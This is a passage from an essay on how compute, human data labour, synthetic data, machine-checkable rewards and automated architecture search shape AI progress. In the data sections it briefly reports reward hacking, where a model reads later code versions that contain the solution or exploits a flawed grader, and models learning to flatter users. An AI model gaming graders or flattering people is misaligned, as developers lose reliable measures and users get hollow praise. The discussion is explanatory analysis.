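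AI is also reducing the work needed to write fast software for a chip. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports that coding agents wrote GPU routines that ran substantially faster than those in an established library. People redirected the agents when they got stuck but wrote none of the code. Chun (2026), in *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop*, used agents to write code for a little-known chip from FuriosaAI, a task in which language models normally make many mistakes. The agents wrote their own notes on the chip's programming language and measured how the chip behaved. In 12 days they made three routines 9.3 times as fast as the official versions. Both projects worked on routines for running today's language models, so they don't show that agents can do the same for an unusual architecture.

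### Rules, sparse networks and brain-inspired designs

A GPU is fast when it applies the same operation to thousands of numbers at once. A rule-based program checks a condition, follows one branch and then looks up a different fact, so neighbouring calculations have little in common and each can't start until the previous one finishes. CPUs run such programs better, but they do much less arithmetic per dollar.

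Sparse networks skip most of their parameters to save computation, but this saves little time if the skipped parameters are scattered at random, because chips read memory and multiply in blocks. Mixture-of-experts models skip whole sub-networks, which suits chips better but can still leave them partly idle. If a layer has 128 experts and sends each token to four of them, each expert receives an average of 128 tokens from a batch of 4,096. With 8-bit numbers, that gives at most 256 operations for each byte of parameters, under half of what an H100 needs to stay busy.

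In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that their training software slowed down as they added experts, even though the useful work per token barely changed. Each expert added parameters to store and gradients to exchange, whether or not it was used. They rewrote the software to keep each expert in place and send tokens to it, and to handle uneven batches without instructions from the CPU. The new version trained a model with 1.2 trillion parameters at 858 trillion FLOP per second on each chip.

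Brain-inspired designs suit standard chips even less. Hooker notes that brains learn through local changes and don't activate everything for every input, while deep networks adjust all their parameters through one global calculation. Engineers have built neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons more closely, but Hooker expected funding to remain the obstacle for hardware without an immediate commercial use.

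### Utilisation in recent training runs

*Neurograf v1* (2026) and *EngGPT2* (2026) describe recent European language models, and *MLSYSIM* (2026) collects figures for two larger runs from earlier years.

| Model | Chips | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurograf, most sizes | 4 H100s | about 50% |
| Google's PaLM | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% |
| Meta's Llama 3, largest version | 16,384 H100s | 38% to 43% |
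| EngGPT2 | A100s | 21% on average |

Reflection's Beam ran at 21% during pretraining, or 18% including restarts. Both EngGPT2 and Beam are mixture-of-experts models, which may explain part of the gap. The percentage can be lower in later stages, and EngGPT2 stayed well below 10% throughout post-training.

These percentages depend on which arithmetic people count and which peak they compare it with. PaLM's figure rises from 46% to 58% if it includes arithmetic that the chips repeated to save memory. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run whose figure rises from 26% to 33% for the same reason. Tao and colleagues' 858 trillion FLOP per second is about 38% of the chip's 16-bit peak, but they did much of the work in 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) notes that 4-bit training can exceed 100%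 of the 16-bit peak.

### Communication between chips

The simplest way to spread training over many chips is data parallelism, in which each chip holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every batch, the chips combine their corrections to the model's parameters, and each chip receives about two numbers per parameter. For a 10-billion-parameter model with two-byte numbers, that is 40 gigabytes, which takes 0.8 seconds over a 400-gigabit-per-second link. If the batch is 4 million tokens and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, 64 chips spend 9.4 seconds computing, so the exchange adds little time. With 1,024 chips and the same batch size, computing takes 0.6 seconds, but the exchange still takes 0.8 seconds.

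A bigger batch gives each chip more work between exchanges. Above the critical batch size, however, the extra text barely improves each correction, and most of the added computation is wasted. Engineers can also split individual matrices across chips (tensor parallelism), put experts on different chips (expert parallelism), or give each chip a few layers and pass the work along (pipeline parallelism). In a simple pipeline with P stages and a batch cut into m pieces, the chips are idle for a fraction

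(P − 1) / (P − 1 + m)

of the time. Eight stages and eight pieces waste 47%, while 64 pieces waste 10%. But smaller pieces lower the arithmetic intensity, so the chips wait longer for memory instead. Better schedules can remove the idle time by using more memory. Engineers also try to communicate while the chips are computing, though Tao and colleagues found that this can slow the computation by more than it saves.

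Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these limits for a three-month run on H100-era hardware. They estimated that utilisation starts to fall noticeably above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible because even the smallest message takes some time to arrive. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than a hundredth of the lower figure. They estimated that faster links between chips could raise both figures by up to a factor of 100. Going further would take much larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers, because training has to finish each batch before starting the next, and each layer within a batch before the one after it.

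## The human labour inside systems trained at scale

Better chips and software make a training run cheaper, but the model still needs something to learn from. People wrote most of the text that language models are trained on. They also choose which text to keep, and after pretraining they write sample answers, rate the model's attempts and give it problems to solve. If this work has to grow with the computation, computation has replaced less human effort than Sutton's examples suggest.

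### Writing the text

Developers took most of their text from the web without paying for it. *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) lists what some have reportedly paid since. Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts, and OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp up to $250 million over five years. Anthropic settled a lawsuit brought by authors for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

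In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models. They assumed that a writer produces 30 words a minute and earns $3.85 an hour, or about $2 per thousand words. Even at that price, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the models.

The largest version of Llama 3, for example, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words if a token averages three quarters of a word. Writing them would take 6.3 billion hours, or some 3 million person-years, about 1,500 times the labour that went into Cyc. The writing would cost $24 billion. At the H100 rental price used earlier, the training run would cost about $113 million, roughly a two-hundredth as much.

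Kandpal and Raffel's rate is too low for writing that takes thought. At that rate, a 100,000-word book would be worth $214, a fourteenth of what Anthropic agreed to pay per book. But nobody has to pay the full replacement cost, because the writers had their own reasons for writing, one copy of a text can train any number of models, and much of the web is repetition that no one would commission. Kandpal and Raffel argue that developers ought to pay these writers, but that doesn't mean developers will have to.

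### Choosing what to keep

OpenWebText, a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, so unpaid readers did much of the sorting. Newer collections such as UltraFineWeb start from scrapes of the whole internet and use a trained classifier to pick out pages likely to improve a model. Researchers who design and test these filters now do most of the paid labour, and developers don't publish its cost separately.

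This sorting may have improved pretraining more than better model designs have. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) gathered public text collections and published model recipes (architecture and training settings) from 2019 to 2025. They trained models from scratch on combinations of the two, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. They calculated how much compute the newer data and recipes saved. The six-year figure for both together is derived from their yearly figure.

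| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Compute-equivalent gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | 12.0 | 1.51 |
| Better model recipes | 3.7 | 1.24 |
| Both together | about 15 | 1.57 |

Patel and Han conclude from the test scores that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. If they were, the gains should multiply to about 44, but the combined gain was only 15 because better recipes added little once the data was good.

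The choice of tests may exaggerate the importance of data. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, makes a similar claim about data but points out that newer datasets are designed with benchmarks in mind. Alibaba's Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages and probably contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile gave worse results than training on OpenWebText, even though the Pile contains patents, legal opinions and scientific papers that would help with other tasks. One reader objected that Patel and Han should have measured how well the models predict text. They had decided against this because each model was trained on different text.

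The experiment also used only a ten-millionth of the compute in a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text and would otherwise have to train on a small, good collection dozens of times. They think better recipes were valuable mainly because they kept large runs from breaking down, a benefit that researchers can't observe in small runs. Gundlach and colleagues had estimated the gain from better data at threefold or less, though they called that figure highly uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* acknowledges that most software progress might come from data quality.

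Even if Patel and Han are right, their result has little bearing on paid annotators. Most of their collections consist of text selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so the gain came from sorting existing text. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they quote, notes that automated researchers could do much of this work by testing one filter after another.

### Demonstrations and ratings

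A newly pretrained model can continue any text, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it on demonstrations, which are good answers written by people. Casual workers used to write many of these, but professionals increasingly do so. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions an OpenAI project that reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples.

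Kandpal and Raffel put annotation in general at $1 to $50 an hour. Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories, quotes $75 to $200 an hour or more, according to Lee. Some demonstrations are recordings of people working on a computer. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports Chinese prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan ($150 to $440) for a record of one user's actions, and about 10,000 yuan ($1,500) for a complete piece of work.

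Rating answers takes less skill than writing them. A rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

This is the chess rating formula on a different scale. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher should win 88%. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

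*Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, reports pay of around $30 an hour at Surge AI, one of the largest suppliers. At that rate, a comparison that takes six minutes costs $3. The feature also describes how crude the signal is. Models easily learn to tell users they have made an excellent point but have much more trouble learning to check facts against reliable sources.

### Problems and environments

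Reasoning models and agents learn by attempting tasks and getting a score. Each task needs an instruction and a grader, which may be a program or another language model. The task takes place in an environment, such as a copy of a code repository or an imitation of a travel website, which determines what actions the model can take and their effects. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI laboratories about how they make and buy these tasks and environments.

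| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the ordinary price |

Engineers build the environments, and people who know the subject and have used AI models heavily supply the tasks. A task has to be hard but possible. Common training methods compare several attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails. If the model succeeds 2% of the time, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including at least one success. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 6%.

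Tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time, so suppliers have to keep making harder ones.

Careful work on a task can save computation. Mechanize, a start-up that builds environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute per task during training. If half of a supplier's $200 tasks have faulty graders, each usable task costs $5,200, including the compute wasted on the faulty ones. A $2,000 task that always works costs $4,400 with compute. In this case labour and compute are complements, because spending more compute per task makes a badly made task more expensive.

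Faults in training and test tasks are common. According to Huxiu, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, after finding serious problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In one programming environment, a model could look up later versions of the code, which contained the solution.

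### What expert data costs beside compute

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang, 2025) argues that expert data already costs more than the computation used to train on it. Zhu and Kang compared the estimated combined 2024 revenue of major data companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the compute cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year, such as GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1. The revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

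The comparison leaves out experiments, which take most of a laboratory's compute. If final runs made up about a tenth of research compute everywhere, as at OpenAI, the data would have cost about 30% as much as all that compute. The revenue total also covers every customer of these companies, while the compute total covers only a handful of models. The revenue figures are uncertain too. Zhu and Kang quote a report that Scale AI's revenue was $870 million in 2024, but SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* gives more than $1.4 billion.

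Zhu and Kang also looked at two models whose developers had published details. MiniMax-M1 used about 140,000 samples and $500,000 of compute in reinforcement learning. At an assumed $100 per sample, the data would have cost $14 million, 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a small database model, used 600 samples and $360 of compute, so at the same price its data would have cost 167 times as much as the compute. The data would still cost more than the compute for both models at $10 per sample. But the $100 price assumes that a person makes each sample, and developers can get samples much more cheaply from existing collections or other models. The compute figure for MiniMax-M1 also leaves out its pretraining.

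Spending has grown quickly since then. In *A Stargate for Data*, Depue estimates payments to outside data companies at roughly $7 billion a year, excluding the laboratories' own work. *Feeding the machine* gives a rough figure of more than $10 billion for the laboratories' data spending. For comparison, OpenAI alone spent about $19 billion on research and development in 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI's Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026). Environments are a smaller expense. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in a year.

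Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of AI models, according to 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI"数据工厂"，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*. About two thirds goes to its contractors, who include lawyers, doctors and researchers with doctorates. At $100 an hour, their share would pay for about 2,000 person-years of work in six months, as much as Cyc took in 40 years. In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), expects demand for specialised knowledge to keep growing as models improve, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

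Estimates of Chinese spending on AI data are hard to reconcile. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's entire budget for high-end data at no more than 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. The two estimates may cover different kinds of data.

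Depue expects laboratories to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030, about 14 times his current figure. He assumes they will invest in data on the same scale as compute, because free text is running out and models learn much less from each example than people do. A more efficient way of learning would weaken that forecast.

### Whose knowledge counts

Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that the extra data used to scale language models is itself human knowledge, although these models are usually cited as proof that computation beats human knowledge. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* (2026), for instance, describes scaling as training larger models on more data with more compute. Sutton's essay was about the knowledge researchers build into their own systems, which leaves a loophole for knowledge that enters through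 the training text.

She thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled people. A game program can generate as many games as it needs, choose which positions to study and use the rules to determine the result. Language models need text that people have written, so developers have to take what exists, and its quality depends on why the writer wrote it. In her view, scaling therefore made AI more dependent on human knowledge and gave researchers less control over what that knowledge was.

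Rogers also sees old habits returning in data ablations, experiments in which developers choose training text by how much it raises their scores on particular tests. Developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern, much as the builders of rule-based systems wrote hundreds of patterns. This covers common cases well, since they appear in almost any large sample, but it misses rare ones, and nobody knows which. She wants methods that trace a model's output to the people whose work it drew on, so that developers can reward those people.

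Sutton partly agrees. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about language models and his essay in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Sutton called it an interesting question whether the models are a case of the bitter lesson. They use massive computation, he said, but "they're also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relies on human knowledge and loses.

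The usual reply to Rogers is that a general method absorbed this knowledge, so the designers never had to code it. A model learns both tax law and Python from text through the same training procedure, without anyone interviewing experts. Pretraining does seem to be a general method in this sense, and this explains how language models could draw on 1,500 times as much labour as Cyc at almost no cost to their developers.

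The reply is weaker for the later stages. A developer who pays bankers to build spreadsheets has decided which skill the model lacks and bought examples of it, which is close to what a knowledge engineer did. Rogers cites OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever's argument that current reinforcement learning takes more knowledge engineering than pretraining did. The learning method is still general, but it needs new human work for each new skill unless the skills transfer to other tasks. Forethought judges that this transfer is still limited.

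Patel thinks Sutton dismisses human data as a starting point too quickly. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (2025), he argues that imitation can help models learn from experience later. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he compared human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but weren't a dead end for civilisation. Sutton replied in the interview that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods afterwards, but in practice they got locked into the human-knowledge approach.

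### Synthetic data and AI feedback

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* projected that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. Developers can stretch this stock with synthetic data, which is training material that a program produces. A model can turn an encyclopedia article about grebes into 50 quiz questions, or rewrite a messy web page as a clear explanation. Rogers says this improves a model's grasp of form but not of content, because the facts still have to come from people. Rogers is right about facts such as the size of a grebe's wings, but the argument is less convincing for mathematics, where a program can derive results that nobody had written down.

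Synthetic data can also spread a small amount of expert work over many examples. 姚 (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, describes a project by the data company Snorkel AI and an American cancer centre to find patients with a particular type of tumour. Specialists wrote eight rules for classifying medical records, as they would have for an expert system, then refined them against 3,200 records that experts had labelled by hand. The rules produced training examples for a network, and the resulting model was 93% accurate.

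*Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* proposes using most of the compute to select, rewrite and generate text, and reports that the better data makes training six to nine times as efficient. That leaves a fifth of the compute for training, so the first model turns out as if it had been trained with 1.2 to 1.8 times the original compute. The gain is larger when later models reuse the data.

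Models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than those that also get some human text, according to Forethought. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further, calling synthetic data "a big mistake" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Buyers may also get synthetic data without knowing it. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the workers' pay fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan per item. The first 5% was careful human work and the rest was padding. Laboratories now test the data they buy by training models with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't help.

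AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. Other developers have an expert write a rubric, which a model uses to grade answers. If the rubric takes two hours at $100 an hour, it adds $200 to the cost of 10,000 gradings, while paying people $3 for each would cost $30,000. This saves money only if the grading model applies the rubric correctly, and a model in training will find answers that the grading model wrongly scores highly.

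The data companies are themselves replacing some labour with computation. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* reports that Mercor spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, but its experts are contractors, so the salary figure may not include their pay.

### Answers that a machine can check

In mathematics and programming, a program can grade a model's answers without human judgement. It can compare a number with the known answer, run code against a set of tests, or check that each step of a formal proof follows from the last. It can also generate problems, for example by differentiating a function and giving the model the result to integrate. The original function is a correct answer, so the program can produce millions of such problems without further human work. AlphaZero's self-play had the same advantage, since the rules of chess determined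 the result of every game.

The grader's accuracy matters more in training than in an ordinary search, because training makes a model repeat whatever earned a reward. Suppose a model solves a task 3% of the time and the grader always accepts correct answers.

| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | Rewarded answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97% |
| 1% | 76% |
| 10% | 24% |

In the last row, three quarters of the rewards go to wrong answers. The model then learns to produce more wrong answers of the kind the grader accepted, so the error rate rises during training. A proof checker stays close to the first row, but a language model grading a legal opinion may not, and the developer would need lawyers to find out.

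People still have to decide what a checker should accept. A well-designed program and a clumsy one can both pass the same unit tests, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees raised this problem with programming tasks. Many office tasks lack even tests like these. Laboratories are buying imitations of business software so that a program can check, for example, whether the model filed the right expense report. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds training environments (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*).

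Forethought argues that this approach can take models past the best human examples, because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. Sutton accepts that mathematics can work this way, since it mostly means following assumptions to their consequences. He says the physical world is different because a system has to learn what its actions will do. A program can't work out from first principles whether a new drug is safe, and a trial takes years.

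Models improved so quickly at programming because they had abundant data as well as machine checking. lvwerra, in *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, points to the 28 million public code repositories, with more than a billion commits (saved changes) and 500 million merged contributions each year. These record programmers' corrections and discussions as well as their finished work. Depue thinks models would be as good at accounting or legal advice if they had the same amount of data. But code comes with tests that a computer can run thousands of times, while checking an accountant's judgement usually takes another accountant.

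## Using computation to search for better designs

A program can grade a network design, much as it grades a proof or a piece of code, by training a network of that design and measuring its error. Researchers can therefore automate part of their own work by having a computer try one design after another and keep the best.

### The cost of a search

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, divide such a search into three parts. The search space is the set of designs the program may consider, the search method picks which ones to try, and the evaluation method gives each one a score. The cost is

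cost = N × c

where N is the number of designs tested and c is the cost of each test. If a fraction p of the designs are good enough and the program picks at random, it needs 1/p tests on average, so the search costs c/p. With one good design in 100 and ten GPU-hours per test, that comes to 1,000 GPU-hours.

The usual way to lower c is to replace the full test with a proxy that takes less computation, such as training each network for a shorter time or training a smaller version of it. Fully testing 1,000 designs at 100 GPU-hours each takes 100,000 GPU-hours. Running a one-GPU-hour proxy on each design and then fully testing the best 20 takes 3,000.

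A poor proxy cancels most of that saving. Suppose the quality of the designs follows a bell curve and has a correlation of 0.5 with the proxy's scores. The design with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 is then, on average, only as good as the best of about 12 fully tested designs. Those 12 tests would take 1,200 GPU-hours, just 200 more than scoring all 1,000 designs with the proxy. A proxy can also be wrong in a consistent direction, for example when a design that would win at full size does badly in small experiments.

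### Neural architecture search

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used a small recurrent network, the controller, to write descriptions of image networks. For each layer, the controller chose a filter height and a filter width of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, and either 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible networks with 15 layers, before counting the ways to connect them. The program trained each network the controller described on 45,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. It then adjusted the controller to make the choices that produced accurate networks more likely.

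The controller tried 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at a time to train them. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, says the search took two weeks, or about 270,000 GPU-hours, and started the modern revival of the field. The best network had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points below the previous best network of a similar design. A second search found a recurrent unit that beat the LSTM at predicting text.

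Nearly all of this computation trained networks that the program scored and threw away. In *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018) made every candidate part of one large network, so that new candidates could reuse parameters already trained for earlier ones. Their search took under 16 hours on one GPU and reached an error of 2.89%. A 2018 successor to Zoph and Le's system had reached a slightly lower 2.65%, but took at least 32,400 GPU-hours, some 2,000 times as much. But shared parameters are another proxy, because, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out, no candidate can reach its best performance with parameters that also have to serve all the others.

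Li and Talwalkar then tried picking designs at random and stopping the weak ones early.

| Test | Pham and colleagues' search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Error on CIFAR-10 | 2.89% | 2.85% |
| Perplexity on newspaper text | 56.3 | 56.4 |

DARTS, a newer method, still beat random search, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. Li and Talwalkar also examined 12 papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

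Random search did well because p was high. Researchers had filled these search spaces with convolutions and other parts they already knew worked, so many combinations were good. Much of the human contribution had shifted from designing the model to choosing the search space. Building a good search space also takes expert time, which the search was supposed to save.

### Taking people out of the search space

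Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, started from empty programs. Each had three blank functions, for setting up its memory, predicting and learning, and the search could fill them with 65 operations from high-school mathematics. Real and colleagues deliberately left out derivatives and all machine-learning concepts. The search copied evolution:

1. Discard the oldest program in the population.
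2. Pick about ten of the others at random and find the best.
3. Copy it, and usually make a random change, such as inserting an instruction.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. For fitting a linear formula to data, one random program in ten million beat a standard method, and for some other simple tasks, about one in a trillion did. The tests therefore had to be tiny. Each processor core tested 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, and the main experiments ran 10,000 processes for five days. They tested around ten trillion programs or more, nearly a billion times as many as Zoph and Le did.

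The best program distinguished between pairs of CIFAR-10 classes with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a simple hand-designed network. In a more restricted search, evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to work out how each parameter affects the error. Evolution also adapted to the amount of training data. With only 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added noise to their own calculations, a known remedy for scarce data, while none did with 800 examples.

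People already knew all of these techniques, and the networks were far smaller than those in use at the time. Some human choices also remained. For instance, the programs handled one example at a time, so the search could never find a technique that works on batches.

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed automating all of AI design. On what he calls the manual path, researchers invent dozens of building blocks of intelligence and then have to fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm would instead discover its own architectures, learning rules and training environments. Clune thought this path more likely to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. He expected learned designs to replace hand-made ones, as learned features had in computer vision. He also noted that Darwinian evolution had already produced human intelligence this way, using an enormous amount of computation.

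Clune stresses the difficulty of scoring candidates. Selecting bacteria by their IQ test results would achieve nothing, because they would all score zero. Scores can also mislead. Someone who rewarded engineers for heating food faster would never have funded the radar research that led to the microwave oven. Clune proposes having the algorithm invent environments that get harder as the learner improves, which he considers the least understood part of the plan.

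### AlphaEvolve

Random changes usually make a program worse. A language model trained on published code and papers suggests changes that are far more likely to help, which raises p without anyone having to narrow the space by hand. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system from Google DeepMind that works this way:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores the result.
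2. AlphaEvolve takes one program from its database, along with some other good ones for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model replies with specific edits. A fast model supplies most of the ideas and a stronger one supplies occasional better ones.
4. The system runs the edited program on easy tests first, and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the current leaders, and goes back to step 2.

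AlphaEvolve needed thousands of suggestions, whereas FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, used millions. Because there are fewer suggestions to test, each test can use up to about 100 hours of computing.

| Problem | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovered 0.7% of all computing capacity |
| A matrix-multiplication routine used to train Gemini | 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1% |
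| FlashAttention code for one transformer | 32% faster |
| Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers | 48 multiplications instead of 49 |
| More than 50 open problems in mathematics | Matched the best known answer on about 75%, beat it on about 20% |

The second row shows that a large speedup in one component can save little time overall. The 23% speedup cut training time by only 1%, which implies that the routine accounted for about a twentieth of that time. Still, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $310 million, as calculated earlier, so a 1% saving is worth about $3 million. The search also took days, whereas engineers had needed months.

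Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. It did worse without the database of earlier programs, without background information in the prompt, or with only a small language model. They restrict the system to problems that a program can score, which rules out anything that needs a laboratory experiment done by hand.

People have to write that score, and this can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scoring rules that would steer it towards valid solutions. In neural architecture search, the human effort had gone into the search space instead.

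Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review of the system's first year, says that engineers now regularly use it to design TPU chips. The system found better rules for managing cached data in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. It also doubled the training speed of a large transformer at the payments company Klarna. Google DeepMind chose these examples itself, and METR (2026) observed in July that such reports are biased towards successes and seldom show how much human effort the same gain would have taken.

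### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a better comparison. Competitors try to train a model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100s. In April, METR (2026) classified all 77 records that 36 contributors had set between May 2024 and March 2026. Those records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup.

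Most of this improvement took no deep insight. Shallow and moderate changes, such as upgrading a library or adapting a known method, together gave a factor of about 21, and deeper changes gave a further factor of 1.5. Grouped by origin, ideas taken directly from papers or libraries gave a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3 and new inventions 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records relied on a new invention, compared with a third of the later ones, presumably because contributors had used up the ready-made ideas. That early invention was Muon, an optimiser later used in two very large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

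Four records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, credit an AI agent together with a person. METR rated them shallow to moderate, about the same as a random sample of recent human records. One agent, Station, discovered that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for months. Nobody has disclosed how much computation the agents used, how many attempts failed, or how closely people directed the agents. The training data for the agents' language models may also have included the relevant ideas.

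In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun in which competitors may change little except the optimiser and its settings. The aim is to reach the target in as few training steps as possible. The agents did about 10,000 runs, using 14,000 hours on H200s, a successor to the H100. Even at the H100's lower rent, those hours would cost about $38,000. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 60 (2%) fewer than the human record of 2,990.

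People then got the step count down to 2,600, the human record in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which covers 153 runs by 18 models. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step starting point and the human record. The conditions were probably harder than in May, since Claude Opus 4.8 only got down to 3,018 steps here, whereas its predecessor had reached 2,930.

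### Architectures found by agents

Speedrun competitors mostly refine a given model. Other researchers have asked agents for new architectures, and tested whether the results survive at larger sizes.

*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better versions of DeltaNet. DeltaNet is a form of linear attention, a family of designs whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Language-model agents proposed each design, wrote the code, trained the network and analysed the result.

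| Stage | Model size | Designs tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million parameters | 1,773 | 1,350 beat DeltaNet |
| First check | 340 million | about 150 | 105 beat the best earlier designs |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 5 | Average gain of 0.56 points over DeltaNet |

The best of the five gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet on the average of 14 tests, and the weakest gained 0.07. Mamba2, a strong human design, gained 0.34. The five gained an average of 0.77 points on tests that the agents had used during the search and 0.29 on new ones, so much of their advantage, though not all, was specific to the familiar tests. Differences this small are also hard to trust, since a human-made refinement of DeltaNet scored more than six points below the original on one test of yes-or-no questions.

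The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. Xu and colleagues gave them about 150 notes distilled from 100 papers on linear attention. When a language model classified the agents' ideas, it traced about half of them to these notes. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, starts its architecture search from a library of the same size.

In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) tested far fewer designs and used much more computation on each. They ran 16 copies of GPT-6 Astra and gave each the background of a different discipline, such as dynamical systems or Bayesian filtering. A scheduler chose which copy made the next proposal, favouring those whose past ideas had worked but leaving some turns for those it had seldom tried. Two reviewers could reject a proposal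 before it used any training compute. Without the disciplinary backgrounds, the search stopped improving early.

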